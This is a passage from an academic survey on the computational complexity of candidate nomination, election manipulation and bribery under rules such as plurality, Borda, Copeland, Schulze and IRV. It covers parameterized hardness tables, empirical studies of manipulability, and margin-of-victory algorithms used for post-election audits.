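Restricting the electorate to a line helps more with Necessary President than with Possible President. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that Necessary President takes polynomial time under plurality if the electorate is single-peaked. Misra proved the same for single-crossing electorates, in which the voters can stand in a row so that, for any two candidates, all voters who prefer one are to the left of all who prefer the other. Possible President stays NP-complete even if voters and candidates are points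 on a line, each voter prefers nearer candidates, and no party has more than two members. Misra gave an algorithm for that setting that proceeds along the line and runs in FPT time for t, but left open whether Possible President is also FPT for t on all single-peaked or all single-crossing electorates.

### One rival at a time

Under Borda, the two questions have very different answers. Cechlárová and colleagues proved in 2023 that Possible President is NP-hard, even with parties of two. Necessary President takes polynomial time, which Cechlárová and Schlotter found somewhat surprising. Their algorithm looks for nominations that make p lose:

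1. It tries every candidate w from another party as the rival who will overtake p.
2. For every candidate c from the remaining parties, it counts the voters who rank w > c > p and subtracts those who rank p > c > w. The result is the number of points that nominating c adds to w's lead over p.
3. Each remaining party nominates the candidate for whom this number is largest. If w now has more points than p, then p is not a necessary president.

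In the example, six voters prefer a₁ to p and eight prefer p to a₁, so a₁ starts two points behind p. Three voters rank b₁ below a₁ and above p, and none rank b₁ below p and above a₁, so nominating b₁ adds 3 points to a₁'s score relative to p. Nobody ranks b₂ between a₁ and p, so nominating b₂ adds nothing. Party B therefore nominates b₁, and a₁ wins 17 to 16.

The parties can choose separately because a nominee's effect on w's lead doesn't depend on who else is standing. The running time is proportional to m² · n, where m is the total number of potential nominees. Under plurality, a nominee's effect does depend on the other nominees, since a nominee ranked above p takes a vote from p only if no other nominee has already taken it.

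The algorithm does not help with Possible President, because p has to stay ahead of all rivals at once, and a nominee who lowers one rival's score may raise another's. Destructive control is easier than constructive control for the same reason.

Under Copeland's rule, the algorithm can also choose each party's nominee separately, because a nominee affects w's lead over p only through its contests with w and p. For maximin, the algorithm guesses w and the opponent against whom p does worst. Each remaining party then only needs a candidate against whom w gets more votes than p gets against that opponent.

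The two questions also differ under plurality when there are few voters. Misra asked whether Possible President is in FPT for n, and the answer is no unless FPT = W[1]. But Necessary President is in FPT for n, and even for the number of different rankings. For each rival w, Cechlárová and Schlotter's algorithm guesses which voters end up voting for w, which for p, and how the others divide into groups with a common choice. It then matches each group to a party with a suitably placed candidate. These candidates may take votes from one another, since that does not reduce w's lead over p. In Possible President such shifts matter, because one of these nominees might end up with more votes than p.

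### Results for both questions

Every W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard case of Possible President is also in XP, and the NP-hardness results hold even when each party has at most two candidates.

| Rule | Few voters | Few parties (parameter t) |
|---|---|---|
| plurality | W[1]-hard for n, even combined with t; FPT for n combined with the size of the largest party | W[2]-hard |
| d-approval, fixed d ≥ 2 | W[1]-hard for n, even with parties of two | W[2]-hard |
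| Borda | NP-hard with 3 voters | W[1]-hard, even with 6 voters |
| Copeland | NP-complete from 2 voters, or from 3 if a draw is worth a full point | W[1]-hard, even with 4 voters |
| maximin | polynomial up to 3 voters, NP-complete from 4 | FPT |
| Schulze | polynomial for 2 voters, NP-complete from 3 | FPT with 3 voters; W[1]-hard with 8 |

For Necessary President, the W[1]- and W[2]-hardness results concern the task of finding nominations that make p lose:

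| Rule | Few voters | Few parties (parameter t) |
|---|---|---|
| plurality, d-approval with fixed d, veto | FPT for n | W[2]-hard |
| Borda, Copeland, maximin | polynomial | polynomial |
| ranked pairs | coNP-complete with 12 voters | W[1]-hard, even with 20 voters |
| Schulze | polynomial for 2 voters, coNP-complete from 3 | W[1]-hard, even with 7 voters |

The easy cases with two or three voters have a simple explanation. Under maximin with three voters, p can win outright only by beating every other nominee. Suppose p wins outright but loses to some nominee c. Then p's score is at most 1, so every other nominee scores 0, which means all three voters prefer some other nominee to them. Starting from c, we can keep moving to a nominee whom all three voters prefer to the current one. We can never return to an earlier nominee, so we must end at p. But then all three voters prefer p to c, which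 contradicts p losing to c. Each of the other parties therefore needs only one candidate whom p beats, and the parties can choose separately.

### Copeland, maximin and Schulze with few parties

Possible President is NP-complete with four voters under both Copeland and maximin, but having few parties makes it tractable only under maximin. The hardness proof for Copeland starts from the same problem as the proof for adding candidates under plurality. The problem is to choose one point of each colour in a network so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. In the version of the proof where a draw is worth less than a full point, each colour becomes a party. The nominee p beats one extra candidate and draws with everybody else. Two nominees of different colours draw if they are linked, and otherwise the one whose colour comes earlier in a fixed order wins.

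If all the nominees are linked, only p has a win, so p wins the election. If any pairs are not linked, the nominee of the earliest colour among those pairs has at least one win and no defeats, and so at least as many points as p. For p to be the sole winner, the parties must therefore choose nominees who are all linked to one another.

Under maximin, one bad contest is enough to keep a rival's score down. The algorithm in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* guesses p and p's final score, and assigns every other party an opponent whose nominee must keep that party's nominee below this score. With five parties, there are at most 4^4 = 256 such assignments, however many members the parties have. Because each party has only one assigned opponent, the algorithm can start with a party that is not assigned as an opponent to any other. It discards the opposing candidates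 who could not keep any of that party's members below p's score, then removes the party from the problem. Repeating this leaves only closed loops of parties, which the algorithm shortens one party at a time.

Schulze's rule, which compares chains of victories, has cases of both kinds. Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026) studied both questions for it. With three voters, every victory has a margin of 1 or 3. For p to win, no candidate whom all three voters prefer to p can stand. Once these candidates are removed, p wins exactly if a chain of victories leads from p to every other nominee. The algorithm guesses a tree of parties along which these chains run. With t parties there are at most t^t trees, or 3,125 for five parties. The algorithm then works from the ends of the tree towards p, and in each party keeps only the candidates who beat a remaining candidate in every party directly after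 theirs in the tree.

With eight voters, Cechlárová and colleagues could build elections in which no candidate beats a rival b, so no chain leads from p to b. In these elections, p wins only if the nominations also leave no chain from b to p. The parties nominate points and links of a coloured network, and a single link that doesn't fit the chosen points completes a chain from b to p. For p to win, every link must fit the chosen points, as in the proof for Copeland, so the problem is W[1]-hard for t. The proof for Necessary President is similar, except that the chain would run from p to a candidate who beats b, and p loses if that chain is missing.

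Chains can run through any number of nominees, so even a comparison between p and one rival depends on all the nominations together. This is why Necessary President is hard under Schulze and ranked pairs, although easy under Copeland and maximin.

### Every combination of three parameters

Each of the three quantities, the number of voters n, the number of parties t and the size s of the largest party, can be a constant, a parameter or unbounded. This gives 27 versions of each question. For Possible President under Schulze's rule, three results settle all of them:

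- trying all s^t nominations solves the problem;
- it is NP-hard with three voters and parties of two;
- it is W[1]-hard for t with eight voters.

The two hardness results already hold for a constant number of voters, so in this classification it makes no difference whether n is a constant, a parameter or unbounded. The 27 versions reduce to nine:

| | s constant | s a parameter | s unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
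| t constant | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| t a parameter | FPT | FPT | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| t unbounded | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the last row, the problem is para-NP-hard whenever n or s is a parameter. The same table applies to Possible President under Copeland and, with coNP in place of NP, to Necessary President under Schulze and ranked pairs. For Possible President under maximin, only the entry for unbounded s and parameter t changes; it becomes FPT. Under plurality, the number of voters does matter for Necessary President. If n is a constant or a parameter, the problem is tractable in every case. If n is unbounded, the table applies with coNP in the last row and W[2] in place of W[1].

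A party can use such a table to see which quantities are worth keeping small. Limiting the number of candidates per party, for example, helps only if there are also few parties. An entry that holds a quantity constant is marked hard if the problem is hard for even one value of that quantity. Under Schulze, the entry for few parties is W[1]-hard because of elections with eight voters, although the problem is in FPT with three. The hardness proof covers only even numbers of voters from eight upwards, so the case of five voters, for instance, is still open. Under Copeland, it is open whether Possible President is in FPT for t when there are only two or three voters. For ranked pairs, Cechlárová and colleagues know of no result on Possible President.

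## Whether small parameters make manipulation easy in practice

The hope that computational hardness can protect elections goes back to 1989, when Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued that a voter who cannot work out how to vote strategically may as well vote honestly.

Conitzer and Walsh recount how they supported this with second-order Copeland, a rule that scores each candidate by summing the Copeland scores of the candidates they beat. The greedy method for Borda fails here because the order in which a manipulator ranks the rivals below p changes those rivals' Copeland scores, which count towards p's own score. As under STV, finding a successful vote is NP-hard even for a single manipulator.

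### The objection and the replies

The proofs that manipulation is NP-hard rely on elections with many candidates. With few candidates, a manipulator can test every possible vote, and 20 manipulators facing three candidates have only 53,130 combinations of votes to check. Dorn points out that manipulation, bribery, control and lobbying can all become tractable in this way, so NP-hardness does not make an election safe from them.

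Weighted votes make many rules NP-hard to manipulate even with three or four candidates, but most public elections give everybody one vote.

Adding a preliminary round can also make a voting rule harder to manipulate. In the version Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed, candidates meet in pairs and only the majority winner of each pair goes on. This often makes manipulation NP-hard, and sometimes harder still, depending on when officials announce the pairings. But with few candidates, a manipulator who knows the pairings can still test every possible vote.

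A further reply is that a fixed-parameter algorithm may be too slow to use.

### From FPT to easy

The swap-bribery algorithm of Knop and colleagues is a good test of this reply. Under Borda or Copeland, its running time is 2^O(m⁶ log m) times the cube of the input size. For m = 3, m⁶ is 729 and log₂ 3 is about 1.585. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the first factor is about 2^1155, or 10^348, which is far more steps than any computer could perform.

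The older XP algorithm, which lists every possible collection of n votes, has a much better bound when there are three candidates. It lists about n⁵/120 collections, or 8.5 × 10^12 for 1,000 voters, and this number stays below 2^1155 until the electorate reaches about 10^70 voters. Knop and colleagues describe XP algorithms as generally impractical, but for three candidates this one has the better bound in every electorate that could exist.

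Downey and Fellows proposed the klam value to measure how far such bounds are useful. It is the largest parameter value for which the exponential factor is at most 10^20, a rough limit on the steps any computation could take. The rest of the running time may grow no faster than the cube of the input size. With hidden constants set to 1, some of the algorithms in earlier sections have these values:

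| Problem and parameter | Exponential factor | Klam value |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, size of the cover k | 1.2738^k | 190 |
| STV with one manipulator, candidates m | 1.62^m | 95 |
| Kemeny rankings, candidates m | 2^m | 66 |
| swap bribery under Borda with few types of voter, candidates m | m^(m²) | 5 |
| lobbying by Lenstra's theorem, issues m | v^(2.5v) with v = 2^m | 3 |
| swap bribery under Borda or Copeland, candidates m | 2^(m⁶ log m) | 2 |

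The guarantee in the last row is useful only with two candidates, and a briber doesn't need it then because buying the cheapest votes is enough. Bredereck and colleagues warned in 2014 that results based on Lenstra's theorem might be "of classification nature only".

However, a klam value is based on a proven worst-case bound, and programs can be much faster on real inputs. Lobbying has a klam value of 3 issues, yet a standard solver easily handled up to 60 issues from the German parliament. Integer programs have also found Kemeny rankings of hundreds of candidates. The defenders are right that an FPT theorem does not give a briber a usable program, but a briber may still have a fast program when the proven bound is slow.

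### What W[1]-hardness promises

A proof of W[1]-hardness shows that, unless FPT = W[1], no fixed-parameter algorithm solves every instance of a problem, but an attacker often doesn't need one. Shift bribery under Copeland's rule is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of voters, yet a campaign facing ten voters and five candidates has at most 5^10 combinations of positions to try, which is fewer than ten million. If finding the cheapest plan takes too long, the approximation scheme of Bredereck and colleagues finds one that costs only slightly more, at least when there are very few voters.

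A hardness result also covers only one parameter. The same problem is in FPT when parameterized by the number of candidates, so a defender needs hardness for every parameter that is small in the elections concerned. Bredereck and colleagues note that nearly tied elections are tempting targets because a few moves may be enough. When parameterized by the number of moves, shift bribery is in FPT under Borda and maximin but W[1]-hard under Copeland. This is an advantage for Copeland, although this hardness result is also only about the worst case.

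### How often random votes allow manipulation

Researchers have studied typical elections by proving theorems about random votes. In the simplest model, impartial culture, every voter is equally likely to pick any of the m! rankings of the m candidates.

For three candidates, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random false vote by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. The exceptions are rules close to a dictatorship or to one that only ever elects two of the candidates. For four or more candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, prove that the share of manipulable elections is at least

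ε² / (10⁴ · n³ · m³⁰)

under every rule that treats candidates alike. Here ε is the smallest share of elections in which the rule and a dictatorship produce different winners. They conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), by Mossel and Miklós Rácz, drops the condition that the rule treats candidates alike. It also shows that the search for a manipulation can be limited to randomly shuffling four neighbouring candidates in one voter's ranking. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least one divided by a polynomial, so the expected number of attempts is at most polynomial.

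These bounds are as far from practice as the one for swap bribery. With 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, Isaksson and colleagues' formula guarantees that at least one election in about 10^30 is manipulable, and Mossel and Rácz's guarantees one in about 10^288. The theorems show that manipulable elections don't become exponentially rare under uniform votes, but not that they are common.

Conitzer and Walsh report a sharper result for coalitions, a theorem by Lirong Xia and Conitzer on generalized scoring rules, which include Borda, Copeland and STV. Under some assumptions about the votes, a coalition much smaller than √n, where n is the number of voters, almost never has a way to change the result, and a much larger one almost always does. With a million voters, √n is 1,000. If the pattern already holds at that size, a coalition of 50 has little reason to look for a manipulation, and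 one of 50,000 will usually have a successful one available.

Working out how to vote may also be simple for a coalition. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that a coalition that can affect the result at all can usually choose between only two winners. It can find one of them, a, by working out who wins if its members vote arbitrarily. Then, for each other candidate, it checks whether that candidate wins if all its members rank that candidate first and a last.

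### Experiments on STV

Bartholdi and Orlin called STV "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today" in its computational resistance to manipulation. Walsh tested this claim in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010). In most of the experiments, one manipulator knows all other votes and wants a randomly chosen candidate to win. Walsh varied the numbers of candidates and voters from 1 to 128 and tested 1,000 elections at each setting.

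The program replays the count round by round and checks whether the manipulator's vote could change who drops out. It explores two branches only when the answer is yes. An earlier version by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang has the guarantee of about n · 1.62^m steps. Walsh's version also abandons a branch when the chosen candidate drops out and stops at the first success. With uniformly random votes, the averages were:

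| Candidates, and as many voters | Earlier version: branches | Time | Walsh's version: branches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 570 | 0.63 s | 55 | 0.09 s |
| 64 | 14,676 | 33 s | 963 | 3 s |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 6,538 s | 159,221 | 177 s |

The guaranteed bound of 1.62^m is over 10^26 for m = 128 candidates. When Walsh held the number of voters fixed, the search grew only as 1.008^m. The search grows faster in the table because voters and candidates increase together. Going from 64 to 128 candidates multiplies it by 165, which is growth of about 8% per candidate, still far below the 62% in the guarantee.

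The search was also easy on votes sampled from two real decisions. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and in the other, a faculty hiring committee voted.

A manipulator can fail even when the search is easy. The program took longest when there were many candidates and many voters, and in those elections the manipulator had almost no chance of changing the result. Walsh also tested coalitions whose members all cast the same vote. Coalitions of about √n members could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The search was hardest for smaller coalitions, which rarely succeeded.

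Walsh had earlier tested manipulation by weighted coalitions under veto with three candidates, which is NP-complete. He found it hard only when the votes were highly correlated and the election was finely balanced, and adding a single independent voter made it easy again. The Borda heuristics, which go back to *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010), also suggest that hardness gives little protection in practice.

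### Why STV resists coalitions anyway

Single-winner STV, or instant-runoff voting (IRV), resists manipulation well, but computational hardness is probably not the main reason. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) uses a model in which each voter adopts a common ranking with probability θ and a random one otherwise.

In a plurality election with four candidates and a very large electorate, the leader has a share of θ + (1 − θ)/4 of the first places. The voters who prefer a given rival to the leader make up (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate, and they can all vote for that rival. They win by 45% to 32.5% if θ = 0.1, but lose by 35% to 47.5% if θ = 0.3. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can succeed tends to 1 if θ is below 0.2 and to 0 if it is above 0.2.

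Under IRV the threshold is 0, so in a large electorate even a slight common tendency is enough. The proof relies on a candidate c who has an above-average number of first places in every group of remaining candidates that includes c. Suppose a coalition wants d to win. While d is still in the race, every voter with c on top prefers c to d, so none of them is in the coalition and c keeps their votes. Since these votes give c an above-average number of first places, c is never last and cannot drop out before d.

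*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* extends the model to other rules. For five candidates, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Threshold for θ |
|---|---|
| IRV | 0 |
| plurality with a runoff | 0.09 |
| maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze | 0.14 |
| Kemeny, Dodgson | 0.20 |
| plurality | 0.23 |
| Copeland | 0.25 |
| Borda | 0.50 |
| veto | 1 |

Durand compared this order with 11,215 elections derived from Netflix film ratings and 10,044 from 162 political elections, all with 3 to 11 candidates. The order fitted both collections well, except for a few rules such as Bucklin. Under IRV, a coalition could manipulate fewer than 12% of the Netflix elections, whatever the number of candidates.

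For each rule and election, the program tried to determine whether any coalition could succeed. Among elections with at least five candidates, it left about 5% undecided under Dodgson's rule, 4% under Copeland's in the political data, and very few under most other rules. So even where finding the winner is NP-hard, a program could usually determine whether manipulation was possible. IRV's resistance seems to come from the rarity of successful manipulations, with little added by computational hardness.

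An FPT theorem holds for every election with a small parameter, however people vote. Experiments show only what happens in most elections from a particular source, with no guarantee about the next election, so the choice of source matters. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, reviewed 163 papers and found that 16.2% of those with ranked votes used only impartial culture, a model they call highly unrealistic.

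### Which parameters are small in real elections

Boehmer and colleagues also classified the sizes of the elections in these papers, taking into account real data from PrefLib and from Pabulib, a library of votes on how to spend city budgets:

| Type of election | Candidates | Voters | What is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| groups of friends, small committees | 2–30 | 2–30 | often both |
| political elections | 2–20 | 2,000 or more | candidates |
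| votes in institutions | 2–30 | 30–2,000 | candidates |
| city budgets | 4–200 | 200–100,000 | often neither |
| expert panels, search engines, sports seasons | at least as many as voters | up to 50 | voters |

According to *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), PrefLib's elections from the Debian software project have 4 to 9 candidates, those from Burlington 6, those from the American Psychological Association 5 and the one from Berkeley 4. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) presents 7,582 elections in 25 datasets, whose rankings mostly do not come from people casting votes. These elections tend to have more candidates, with dataset averages ranging from about 20 to over 800. The average number of voters ranges from about 12 to over 1,400.

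The number of votes an attacker must change, k, is rarely small in public elections. Blom, Stuckey and colleagues computed k for 29 American IRV elections in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015). It ranged from 35 to 50,837, with a median of 2,027. Even an algorithm that runs in 2^k time, which has a klam value of 66, would have covered just one of these elections. In contrast, 24 of the 29 had at most eight candidates. For political elections, results parameterized by the number of candidates are therefore much more relevant than results parameterized by k.

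### Knowing how others vote

Nearly all these models assume that the attacker knows every other vote, which Conitzer and Walsh call a rough approximation at best. The usual defense is that problems that are NP-hard with complete information are still NP-hard with probabilistic information. This justifies the assumption in hardness proofs but not in algorithms, because an algorithm that needs every ballot may not help an attacker who has only a poll.

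Bredereck and colleagues suggest that campaigns can learn voters' rankings from polls. But a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or 30,000 votes in an electorate of a million. A campaign would have to pay for a large safety margin, so finding the exact minimum cost would matter little.

Coalitions must also coordinate. Arkadii Slinko and Shaun White consider a voter who calls on like-minded voters to cast a particular false vote. The call is safe if it never leads to a worse result, however many people follow it. Conitzer and Walsh report polynomial-time algorithms for finding safe votes under d-approval, Bucklin and Borda.

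### Margins of victory

After an election, officials have all the ballots and can use a bribery algorithm to help check the result. The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for another candidate to win. Computing it is a form of destructive bribery in which every ballot costs the same. If the number of ballots that might be wrong is below the margin, they cannot have changed the winner.

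Under plurality, the margin is half the difference between the top two candidates, rounded up. Under IRV it is NP-hard to compute, and the last round can be misleading. Blom and colleagues give this example:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a > c > b > d |
| 21 | b > c > a > d |
| 20 | c > a, then the others |
| 5 | d > b > c > a |

Candidate d is eliminated first, then c, who has 20 votes to b's 26. In the last round a beats b by 60 to 26, so 17 ballots would have to change to overturn that result. But if three of the five d voters ranked c second instead of b, b and c would tie on 23. If b lost the tie-break, c would beat a by 46 to 40, so the true margin is only 3 ballots.

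Something similar happened in the Australian seat of Balmain in 2011. The Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round, so the last-round margin was 1,239. But they were 775 votes ahead of Labor when Labor dropped out, so the true margin was at most 388.

The algorithm computes the margin by searching through the possible orders of elimination, building them from the winner backwards. A linear program calculates how many ballots must change to produce a given order. Blom and colleagues avoid most of these calculations with a quick estimate. For b to win in the example, a must drop out before b. But a has 40 first places, and only 26 ballots rank b above a. Each changed ballot closes this gap by at most two, so at least seven must change. Once the algorithm has found the solution with three changes, it can discard every order in which b wins.

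The algorithm took about five seconds or less for each of the 29 elections. The largest field was in Minneapolis in 2013, where 36 candidates allow about 4 × 10^41 orders. The algorithm solved only two linear programs for that election and finished in 1.2 seconds, while an earlier method had not finished after 12 hours. The last-round margin equaled the true margin in 26 of the 29 elections, but in the Aspen city council race it was 162 when the true margin was 35.

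Officials need these numbers because risk-limiting audits check more ballots when the margin is small. A briber could run the same program before the election, but would have to use a forecast of the votes.

The method can also be applied to lost or invalid ballots. After the 2013 Australian federal election, the electoral commission investigated almost 19,000 cases of multiple voting. Officials may know how many ballots are invalid in such cases but not which ones. They can then compute how many ballots must be removed to change the winner, which is the problem of control by deleting voters. For lost ballots, they can compute how many additional ballots could change the result.

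*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) extends the algorithm from single seats to whole parliaments. For STV elections, *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) looks for lower bounds on the margin. A lower bound is enough for an audit because underestimating the margin only means checking more ballots than necessary.
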